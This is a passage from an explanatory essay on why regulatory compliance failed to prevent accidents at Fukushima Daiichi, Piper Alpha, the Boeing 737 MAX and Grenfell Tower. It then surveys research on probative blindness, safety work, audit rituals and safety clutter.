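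3. Repeat the calculation many times, varying the fault's position, depth, direction and angle within reasonable limits.
4. Take the highest and lowest water levels from all these runs, and check that the result exceeds every known tsunami at the site.

TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The highest wave came from a version of the magnitude 7.9 earthquake that struck off Fukushima in 1938, rounded up to magnitude 8.

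The third step added caution only about earthquakes already on the method's list, which was based on historical earthquakes. The JSCE divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight zones and assigned each a largest earthquake based on a past one. The Pacific plate slides under Japan at the Japan Trench, but the JSCE placed no earthquake source in the part of the trench that faces Fukushima because nobody had a record of a great earthquake there. TEPCO therefore could not find out what a new earthquake in the trench would do by varying the known ones.

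As with the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, a clean record was weak evidence of safety because the event was so rare. The reliable catalogue of these earthquakes went back only about 400 years, to the 17th century. If a stretch of the trench produced a great earthquake once every 1,000 years on average, the catalogue would have about a 67% chance of containing none from that stretch.

According to the IAEA, engineers elsewhere had since the 1970s taken the largest earthquake on record in the region, increased its magnitude and assumed it would strike at the point closest to the plant. Where the local record was too short, they used records from places with similar geology. The Pacific rim had produced a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960 and a 9.2 in Alaska in 1964, so the IAEA thinks a magnitude 9 in the Japan Trench was a reasonable assumption. TEPCO had designed the plant for the tsunami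 that reached Japan from Chile, but not for one caused by a similar earthquake near Japan.

The method also gave no specific guidance on the force of the water or the impact of debris, and it did not explicitly account for waves from different parts of a very long fault arriving together. TEPCO's later studies suggest that waves did arrive together at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, making the tsunami much higher there.

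### Evidence for a larger wave

In July 2002, five months after the JSCE published its method, a government body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a long-term assessment of the trench. Its experts concluded that a "tsunami earthquake", which raises a much larger wave than its shaking suggests, could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Honshu to the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. They put the chance of one somewhere in that strip at about 20% in 30 years. The figure fits the three such earthquakes they had identified, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, since three events in 400 years give:

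1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 0.20

The chance of one directly off Fukushima was smaller. In 2003 the experts graded the reliability of both the location and the probability "C", or slightly low.

The second warning came from sediment. In 869 the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami far across the plains north of the plant, and by 2008 researchers had used the sand it left to propose a model of the fault. TEPCO had five boreholes dug near Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini. The two to the north contained tsunami deposits, but the three to the south did not. TEPCO considered this inconsistent with the model and proposed more surveys. But a missing deposit may be weak evidence on this coast. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, cite a Japanese seismologist who attributed the absence to a high cliff that had stood at the site. They also point out that a 1974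 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis already listed 19 studies of the 869 event. TEPCO calculated that water from a repeat of that tsunami would stay below the reactor buildings but would cover the ground where the seawater pumps stood by more than 4 metres. Those pumps carried heat away from the reactors and cooled most of the emergency generators.

TEPCO's own probabilistic study, presented at a conference in July 2006, put the frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres at between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years. TEPCO was testing a prototype method and did not interpret the result as the real frequency of tsunamis at the site, so the study gave it little reason either to act or to dismiss the risk. Taken at face value, the figures made flooding a minor risk, since the IAEA's safety objective for existing reactors allows severe core damage about once in 10,000 years of operation.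 But they are hard to reconcile with the government assessment. If one in ten of the tsunami earthquakes expected in that assessment flooded the plant (an invented share), flooding would occur about once in 1,300 years.

In 2008, a TEPCO affiliate took the fault model of the 1896 earthquake, placed it in the trench off Fukushima as the government assessment implied, and applied the JSCE's procedure. It calculated a wave of 15.7 metres at the southeastern edge of the site and water about 2.6 metres deep beside the Unit 4 reactor building. The same procedure had produced 5.7 metres in 2002, and most of the difference came from adding a source in the trench.

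### A reason to wait

TEPCO and NISA had discussed the government assessment within weeks of its publication, according to Justice Mamoru Miura's dissenting opinion in *2021 (Ju) 342*, a 2022 Supreme Court of Japan judgment on the state's liability for the accident. In August 2002 TEPCO told NISA that there was no historical record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. NISA told the company to find out why the government's experts disagreed. TEPCO asked one of them, who said the group had concluded, over his or her objection, that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. TEPCO then used the JSCE method, which was written to estimate a hazard, as a reason to leave this one out. It told NISA that it could not assume a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima under that method and would treat the possibility as a matter of probability. NISA accepted this.

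Japan did not make upgrades to existing plants compulsory until after the accident. In September 2006 its Nuclear Safety Commission issued a new seismic guide that required plants to withstand any tsunami that might reasonably occur during their operating life, even an extremely rare one. The guide covered earthquakes in detail but did not specify a tsunami height or a method for calculating one. NISA told operators to re-check their existing plants against the guide. By the end of 2010 it had received reports on three of Daiichi's six units, none of which covered tsunamis. The plan was to finish the tsunami checks by 2016, ten years after the guide was issued. Japan also had no requirement for periodic reviews of a site's hazards.

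TEPCO commissioned the 2008 calculation for this re-check. When it received the result, it began to study countermeasures, then stopped and decided to ask the JSCE for more research. TEPCO set up an internal working group on tsunamis in August 2010. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that in November the company presented an analysis with a maximum water level of 5.7 metres at a symposium in Japan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, NISA first learned of the 2008 simulations on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

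The IAEA lists TEPCO's reasons for taking no interim measures:

- No record existed of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima.
- The JSCE method was the accepted standard, and other companies used it.
- The government's disaster council and the local prefectures had not assumed such an earthquake either.
- Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible in the trench.
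- The 869 tsunami needed more study.

These reasons are weaker than they look. The first three all depend on the same gap in the historical record, so the agreement between the JSCE, the council and the prefectures added little independent evidence. The fourth was irrelevant because, in the 2008 calculation, an earthquake of about magnitude 8 was enough to flood the site. The last was a good reason to continue the research, but TEPCO could have protected the generators in the meantime.

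The plant conformed to its licence and to the JSCE method, but a ministerial order also required "appropriate measures" wherever a tsunami was likely to damage a reactor. Miura concluded that the plant had been in breach of this goal-based rule since about July 2003, by which time the ministry could have had a wave calculated from the government assessment. Before the accident, the state had interpreted its powers as too narrow to enforce the rule in this way, which Miura considered a legal mistake.

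### Onagawa and the other plants on the coast

Onagawa, 120 km to the north, was the nuclear plant closest to the earthquake's source. A wave of about 13 metres hit it too, but its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric Power, had planned it in the late 1960s, when the usual reading of the historical record suggested a maximum tsunami of only about 3 metres there. A company committee of civil engineers interviewed local people and also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, although nobody knew how high either had been at the site. The company built the plant at an elevation of 14.8 metres.

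The Onagawa nuclear plant narrowly survived. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, leaving the site at about the height of the wave by the IAEA's figures and less than a metre above it by those of Synolakis and Kânoğlu. Water still reached one basement through a conduit for the seawater pumps, but one of the five outside power lines and some of the emergency generators kept working.

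Onagawa is good evidence for building high when the record is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that Tohoku Electric's engineers were better at questioning the JSCE method. In 2002 the method itself gave 13.6 metres at Onagawa, so the company could follow it without being misled. The estimate was that high because great earthquakes had struck off that part of the coast within recorded history, and its V-shaped inlets amplify waves.

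The Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, is a clearer example of how a second source of evidence can help. The JSCE method gave a tsunami height of 4.88 metres there. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture published its own tsunami scenario, which gave 5.72 metres, and the plant's owner built a higher wall around its seawater pumps. The 2011 wave reached 5.4 metres, higher than the JSCE estimate but lower than the prefecture's. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, a new side wall was finished on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami. Two of the plant's three emergency generators survived and kept the cooling running.

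Luck also mattered. Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant 12 km south of Daiichi, had a JSCE design height of only 5.2 metres, but the wave there was lower than at Daiichi, at about 9 metres, and one outside power line survived.

### The case for the defence

The engineers behind the JSCE method could fairly reply that their calculations worked, since the IAEA agrees that the procedure produced conservative heights when given the right earthquake. As Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out, a 2007 journal article on the method, whose senior author worked for TEPCO, said that the design tsunami should be the highest among past and possible future ones. On that view, TEPCO applied the method too narrowly. But the JSCE also supplied the map of sources, and a company using it as published would have left out the trench off Fukushima. Miura thought the subcommittee had concentrated on how to calculate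 tsunami heights and had not treated the division into zones as a major issue.

The 2008 estimate was also less accurate than it looks in hindsight. It gave 15.7 metres, very close to the 15.5 metres the water reached on the site, but it assumed a much smaller earthquake. The fault in the calculation was 200 km long and 50 km wide, while the real one was about 450 km by 200 km, nine times the area, and the earthquake released more than 20 times the energy. The calculated wave came over the southeastern edge of the site but stayed below ground level along the eastern front, where the reactor buildings face the sea. The real wave came over both sides, and the water near the buildings was up to 5.5 metres deep, about twice the predicted depth.

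TEPCO's critics can therefore show that the company had a credible warning of flooding and delayed acting on it, but it is harder to show that acting on the warning would have prevented the meltdowns.

### What the courts decided

In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on a lawsuit by evacuees against the state for failing to order TEPCO to protect the plant. The majority called the 2008 estimate reasonable and assumed that, if the minister had issued an order, TEPCO would have built a seawall to match it. The wall would have been designed mainly to protect the southeastern side, and would probably not have kept out the water in 2011. The court therefore found no causal link between the state's inaction and the accident, and the state did not have to pay damages. The majority did not decide whether the minister should have acted. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who agreed with the result, wrote that both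 TEPCO and the state seemed "excessively slow" to examine the government assessment.

The ruling depends on the assumption that TEPCO would have built a wall and done nothing else. The majority relied on the practice of the time, which was to keep water off a nuclear site, and Kanno added that no expert before 2011 had seriously argued for more. Miura replied that the authorities had never properly examined the risk, so their failure to consider other measures did not show that the law required none. He argued that a wall takes years to build, and that in the meantime TEPCO would have had to make the rooms containing the emergency power equipment watertight. TEPCO had already made buildings at Fukushima Daini watertight after the 2002 calculation, though against a much smaller flood. It is uncertain whether watertight doors would have held in 2011, but Miura thought they probably would have,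 since the outer walls of the main buildings survived with no significant damage.

Justice Koichi Kusano reached the same result as the majority through different reasoning. He asked what would have happened if the smaller, predicted tsunami had struck the unprotected plant. An earthquake like the one in 1896 would have shaken the site only mildly, so the outside power would probably have stayed on and the reactors might well have survived. But his reasoning relied on coincidences, such as construction work that had left Unit 3 drawing its power through Unit 2 that day, and he wrote that this filled him with horror.

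The criminal case concerned former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and two former vice-presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019 and an appeal court upheld the acquittals, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* reported. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final, according to *News Watch*, the bulletin of the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The case against Katsumata had ended when he died in 2024. The executives' acquittal of criminal negligence does not establish that the plant had adequate protection.

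Forty-two TEPCO shareholders sued five former executives on the company's behalf, NEI Magazine reported. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. It found the fifth, Akio Komori, not responsible, according to Fortune (2022). The Tokyo High Court reversed the order on 6 June 2025. It held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, despite the 2002 assessment, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, TerraDaily reported. The High Court was deciding whether individuals owed their company damages, so its ruling did not settle whether TEPCO or NISA had handled the evidence well.

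Lower courts have followed the 2022 judgment when deciding evacuees' claims against the state. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs but rejected the claim against the government, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The plaintiffs plan to appeal. Under Japanese law a nuclear operator must compensate victims whether or not it was negligent, so an order to pay does not by itself mean a court has found TEPCO at fault.

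## What do Piper Alpha, Grenfell Tower and the Boeing 737 MAX add?

The method TEPCO used at Fukushima left out the relevant earthquake. On Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, the regulators had considered the right hazard, fire, but their rule weakened the protection against it. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the main problem was an old assumption about how quickly pilots react. At Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, the main problem was a product certificate that left out a failed fire test.

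### Piper Alpha and the clogged nozzles

On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha started an oil fire, and black smoke surrounded the living quarters. After 20 minutes the fire burned through a gas pipe between Piper and a neighbouring platform, and the escaping gas became a huge jet of flame. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, 167 people died, most of them in the quarters. About 62 escaped, mainly by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping.

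The platform had a deluge system to spray seawater on a fire, and regulations required the spray to cover the whole production deck. Zotov, in *Safety Cases*, a paper for air accident investigators, explains how this rule backfired. The pumps could lift only a limited amount of seawater to the deck. To spread it over the whole deck, the operator, Occidental, had to use fine nozzles, which corrosion from the seawater kept blocking. Yet much of the deck could not sustain a fire. If Occidental had been free to spray only the dangerous areas, it could have used much larger nozzles that would not have clogged, and those areas would have received more water. If they made up a hypothetical quarter of the deck, they would have received four times as much per square metre.

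Inspectors found the blocked nozzles and had them cleared, but others had clogged by the next inspection. The system was therefore seldom in full working order, even if the records were accurate and every repair was genuine. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), blocked nozzles were a known problem by 1984, and the pipes that fed them were badly corroded too.

The fire pumps never started, so it is hard to tell how much the nozzles mattered on the night. Occidental's staff kept the pumps on manual control during diving work, although a 1983 fire protection audit had recommended ending the practice. After the explosion, nobody could reach them. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that scale would have blocked many of the nozzles even if the pumps had run. Zotov thinks an effective deluge could have stopped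 the fire early. That seems doubtful, because Cullen later said the first explosion had wrecked the system, according to Energy Voice. The rule made the platform's protection worse, but it may have made little difference to how many people died.

According to Zotov, Cullen concluded that complying with detailed prescriptive regulations was not enough to ensure safety, and Britain later required safety cases offshore. But giving operators more freedom helps only if they use it to analyse their hazards, and Occidental had not analysed its hazards systematically. Its managers had reports warning that a fire would be "almost impossible to fight". They still rejected subsea isolation valves and fireproofing as impractical, Cullen said in a 2018 speech covered in The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*. A company with such poor judgement might have pointed its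 larger nozzles at the wrong part of the deck, and a rule requiring full coverage at least guards against that.

Zotov himself wants to keep some prescriptive rules. For example, pilots navigating by sight along a road or coastline must keep it on their left, so that they do not meet aircraft following it the other way. The rule works only if everybody follows it, so no airline could replace it with its own safety case.

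### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both aircraft were nearly new Boeing 737 MAXs, an updated version of a design that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first certified in 1967. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed it down. MCAS did this four times on the Ethiopian flight and more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

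Two official inquiries examined how the 737 MAX had passed certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing had added MCAS largely to comply with the rules. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that without MCAS the aircraft risked failing the FAA's requirements for high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall.

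Certification engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing rated a loss of MCAS "minor" and accepted a probability of 1 in 1,000. It rated a more serious MCAS failure "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", which meant a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by the probability, taken as 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant range of conditions:

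1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

So the system itself needed to be only a thousandth as reliable as the rating suggested. The review team thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

Boeing also counted on the pilots to correct an unwanted activation. It assumed that they would need one second to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved:

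4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing expected a pilot to overcome this without difficulty. After nine seconds the stabiliser would have moved more than twice as far.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before responding. The three-second part dated to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The review team found no study that supported these times. A NASA study had found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. But a manufacturer had to justify its figure only if it assumed pilots would notice a fault in less than one second.

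Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

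The assumption about pilots affected other parts of the safety analysis. Boeing judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than a single one, because it assumed the crew would correct the aircraft's trim each time. In March 2016 its managers approved a version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser further at low speed. Boeing did not update the safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case.

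Boeing's analysis of sensor faults was also flawed because it covered only the worst case, in which one of the two sensors failed and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not redo the analysis after adding MCAS, and it missed how dangerous a single false reading had become. The rules for modified aircraft made this easier to miss because they required Boeing to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not affect them, although it depended on their readings.

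The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many certification decisions on its behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA let Boeing's unit approve about 40% of the project's certification plans at the start and more later. It also delegated MCAS safety documents that it had originally kept for itself. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, and the review team did not object to the practice, but it concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate.

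Boeing had commercial reasons not to draw attention to MCAS. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who granted it did not know about the redesign.

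The expectation that pilots would cope had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew landed safely after cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser. But the person who recognised the problem was a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit. After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the fleet keep flying. That December, three months before the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, the FAA predicted 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS.

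Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House committee's staff called two crashes of a "compliant airplane" clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the technical review, wrote that rules are less likely to cover every scenario as aircraft become more complex, so complying with all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety".

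The aircraft's compliance is open to question, though. The review team agreed that Boeing and the FAA had correctly applied the rules for deciding which requirements the MAX had to meet. But Boeing never assessed MCAS against the requirement on designing equipment for flight crews, and its development process often fell short of the industry guideline it had chosen to follow. It also knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work. The warning was part of the approved design, so this broke the rules, and Boeing concealed it from airlines and the FAA. The four-second assumption is better evidence that compliance can mislead, because Boeing took it from the regulator's own guidance.

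### Grenfell Tower and the certificate

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in Reynobond 55 PE, panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two thin aluminium sheets. In 2019 the public inquiry found that combustible cladding was the "principal reason" the flames climbed so fast, as Fox recounts in The Independent.

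Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or have them folded into box-like "cassettes", as at Grenfell. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had test data from early 2005 showing that the cassettes reacted to fire very dangerously. The riveted panels did much better, achieving Class B on the European scale, which was good enough for a high-rise building. In January 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies construction products, issued a certificate for Reynobond 55 PE. It stated that the panels had achieved Class B and included a diagram of both fixings, but the rating was based only on the riveted test, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24*.

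The BBA also wrote that the panels "may be regarded" as Class 0, the British rating that would have allowed their use on tall buildings. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* reported that the BBA had no test data proving this. Arconic had supported the claim with a test on a different product, a fire-retardant version of the panel.

In later tests, in November 2013, the riveted panels achieved only Class C and the cassettes Class E, and in January 2014 Arconic classified both as E. It told its sales teams to stop using the B rating from February. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in 2024, Arconic nevertheless sent the 2008 certificate to Harley, the cladding contractor, on 23 April 2014 to support the use of the panels. Harley passed it on to Rydon, the main contractor, and Studio E, the architects. A test on one form of the panel was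 thus used as evidence for another form that had failed.

Even an accurate certificate for the panels would not have shown that the wall was safe. A wall also contains insulation, cavities and window surrounds, and a test on one product cannot show how fire will spread through all of them together. B4(1) of the Building Regulations required the external walls themselves to resist the spread of fire adequately.

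Some of the failure was misplaced trust. The firms that received the certificate could have asked which fixing the testers had used, since the diagram showed two, and requested a test report for cassettes. The BBA relied too heavily on Arconic. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* reports that when the BBA reviewed the certificate in 2014, it had spent 16 months trying to get up-to-date data from the company and in the end used information from Arconic's website.

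Arconic's contract with the BBA required it to provide "all test data", but it never disclosed the failed cassette test. When a salesperson asked about the fire rating, a technical manager replied that the cassettes could not achieve Class B and that this had to stay "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two* reported that in 2007 a senior employee had speculated about a fire killing 60 to 70 people in a tower clad with the company's material. Someone at the manufacturer had therefore foreseen the hazard accurately, while the people designing the wall had a certificate that did not indicate it.

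At the hearings, Arconic's witness denied that the company had deliberately concealed the test, but the inquiry was not persuaded. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* says the inquiry blamed much of what happened on "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the cladding and insulation, including Celotex and Kingspan. Arconic did not cut or fold the panels itself, but that does not seem to shift responsibility to the fabricator, because the Grenfell Tower Inquiry pointed out that both the fire tests and the certificate applied to the panels in their finished form.

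The effects of Arconic's dishonesty are hard to separate from those of its customers' misplaced trust, because Arconic could hide the test only while customers accepted a certificate in place of the results. Better paperwork audits would have helped little if the auditor had looked only for a valid certificate.

The inquiry found that the finished building's external walls also failed to meet a legal requirement, B4(1), so Grenfell was not a compliant building that turned out to be dangerous. The requirement was goal-based and directly addressed the hazard, so anyone who had properly checked the walls against it would have found the danger.

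In each of these accidents, more than one premise of the argument from compliance was in doubt. The table lists the premise that each accident illustrates best.

| Accident | Premise that failed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Meeting the standard's requirements keeps each hazard acceptably small | Covering the whole deck required fine nozzles, which clogged |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The assumptions behind the standard still hold | Designers relied on guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds |
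| Grenfell Tower | The records of compliance match what people did | The certificate appeared to cover cassettes, but its Class B rating came from a test on riveted panels |

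## Why do organisations come to treat documents as safety?

Arconic hid a failed fire test, but most of the people who trusted paperwork before these accidents seem to have been honest, and many were capable engineers. Safety researchers have suggested several reasons why such people accept a document in place of an analysis.

### Checks that reassure without informing

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) coined the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance. They see it both in accidents examined with hindsight and in everyday safety work.

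The effect can be large. In the first section's invented example, an inspector who mistook the compliance file for a hazard search that found nothing would have been about 12 percentage points more confident than the file justified.

Probative blindness, as Rae and Alexander use the term, can occur without error or fraud. An engineer who misreads a pressure gauge has made a mistake with a check that could have found the fault. In a fraud, somebody knows the truth, as Arconic's technical manager did. The crew of the *Dali* may have inspected the switchboard correctly and reported honestly, and they would probably still have missed the loose wire. Anyone who felt surer about the wire because of that inspection was probatively blind.

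The three can be hard to separate in practice. At the Nimrod handover, for example, BAE Systems did not mention the open hazards, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading the reports.

The idea explains why more diligence may not help. If a check cannot reveal a fault, repeating it only produces another clean result. The idea also suggests asking, before any check, what result would make us change the plan. But to call an organisation blind, a researcher has to know how confident its people were and how confident they should have been. That is hard to judge after an accident, because the useless checks then look obviously useless. The name also does not explain why organisations keep paying for such checks.

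### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019) offer a reason in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" to mean activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment. The "safety of work" is the actual prevention of injury, such as keeping a roofer from falling.

Provan and Rae divide safety work into four kinds. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, sets them out. Most of the examples below come from their 2020 talk to Australian workplace inspectors, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*

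| Kind of safety work | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that the organisation values and achieves safety | A "safety moment" at the start of a meeting |
| Demonstrated | To prove safety to outsiders | A method statement written because an inspector will ask for it |
| Administrative | To set and follow rules and requirements | Keeping the management system's documents up to date |
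| Physical | To change the work environment | Fitting a guard rail |

Administrative, demonstrated and social safety work can grow without physical safety work because it demands little from the people who run operations. A safety department can write a rule or prepare a file for a client largely by itself, whereas replacing a machine takes money, production time and a line manager's agreement. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds of work. Physical safety work was difficult for them within their organisations, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. The safety professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve.

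Serious accidents are also rare, so a manager can't easily tell whether a site has become safer, but anyone can count completed forms. Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work therefore replaces evidence that the work is safe. They call safety work primarily a performance, but one that companies need, because a company that did none could not convince regulators or customers that it was doing enough and would have to stop operating.

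Regulators have a similar difficulty. They want to know whether people are using the right tools in the right way, but this can change from day to day. Provan and Rae give the example of roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even the company's own staff have to phone the supervisor to find out where a crew is, so the crew always knows that visitors are coming. However, an inspector can read the method statement at any time.

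The distinction helps explain why well-run companies keep up activities nobody can connect to fewer injuries, which otherwise looks foolish. It is less useful for predicting which activities do prevent injuries. Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, but that it is very hard to show what a particular risk assessment changed. The claim about performance is also hard to test, because almost any document has some audience. *Smoke Screen Safety* rejects the four categories, arguing that safety is about helping people tackle risk. This disagreement is partly about words, but an experienced worker warning an apprentice about a tricky job does not fit easily into the table.

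### Rituals, fantasies and secrets

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a related argument about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling its work rather than the work itself, and that organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. In his view, the audit then becomes a ritual that reassures people because it was performed properly.

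*Artefacts of risk management*, an article in the School's magazine Risk&Regulation, looks at risk registers in a similar way. Managers use a register to track risks, but outsiders may later use it to judge whether the managers did their job. The article asks whether accountability might "crowd out" performance, as people start to think about how an entry will look afterwards.

Power's account helps explain why a failed audit so often leads to more auditing. People blame the way the audit ritual was performed and prescribe a better one. The account does not establish how often audits find real faults, which has to be measured.

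In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle, such as a huge oil spill at sea. He called these plans "fantasy documents". The planners had little relevant experience to draw on, but the plans helped to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control.

In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, a review of safety research, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) apply Clarke's term more widely, to many completed audits, safety cases and probability calculations. These documents describe a changing system as if it stood still, and soon go out of date. The wider use covers the Nimrod safety case, which relied on old design papers. Clarke's original idea fits the Nimrod less well, because engineers did know how to prevent that fire.

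Dekker and Pitzer's own explanation is bureaucracy. A large organisation divides its work among specialists and levels of management, so each person sees only a part. "Risk secrecy" can then develop without anyone deciding to keep a secret. People don't pass information on, managers who reward low accident figures discourage bad news, and staff complete the paperwork instead of assessing the risk. Something like this seems to have happened at Synergy with the news about the *Dali*'s fuel pumps. BP warned in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively. Two years later, after six supposedly incident-free years, its Macondo well blew out and killed 11 people.

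Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, which found a correlation of −0.82 between reported incidents and deaths, so fewer reports went with more deaths. Squaring the correlation gives 0.67, so about two-thirds of the variation in one went along with variation in the other. They cite a similar pattern among airlines.

This is good evidence that a low incident count is a poor measure of safety, but much weaker evidence that bureaucracy hides risk. Over 15 years, Finnish firms may have become both safer and more willing to report, without either change causing the other. The figures also cover incident reports, not safety cases or audits. Bureaucracy alone cannot explain why some organisations fail, since the company that built Onagawa on high ground was also a large electric utility.

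### How the paperwork piles up

"Safety clutter" is a newer name for procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do nothing for the safety of operational work. Rae and colleagues defined it in 2018. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, summarise the three ways in which that study thought it arises:

- Duplication, when several activities do the same job.
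- Generalisation, when a rule spreads beyond the work it was meant for, so that office staff follow the same protocols as field workers in dangerous jobs.
- Over-specification, when a simple precaution becomes a long procedure. Provan told the inspectors about a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

Safety clutter accumulates because adding a task is easier than removing one. Organisations often add a form after an accident or a demand from outside, but they seldom have occasion to review the old ones. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes the researcher Ibrahim Shire, who said that none of the organisations in the study had demanded evidence before adding an activity.

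For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from the Australian construction industry. An employers' representative described method statements that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages and that nobody read. The industry responded by adding a short risk assessment card, which the representative agreed did the same job as the statement. A contractor described a company that could track its vehicles in real time but still made drivers fill in a journey form.

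Raheemy and colleagues held three focus groups and visited 11 construction sites. They distinguish "pure" clutter, which has little value in any form, from "conditional" clutter, which would be useful with better design or delivery. A sound risk assessment buried in a 90-page file is conditional clutter, and throwing out the whole file would lose it. Lim and colleagues warn that companies may remove something that protects people.

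Clutter takes up time that supervisors could spend on the few hazards likely to kill someone, and it may make them feel that the paperwork has dealt with those hazards. Both effects are plausible, but Raheemy and colleagues accept that more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries.

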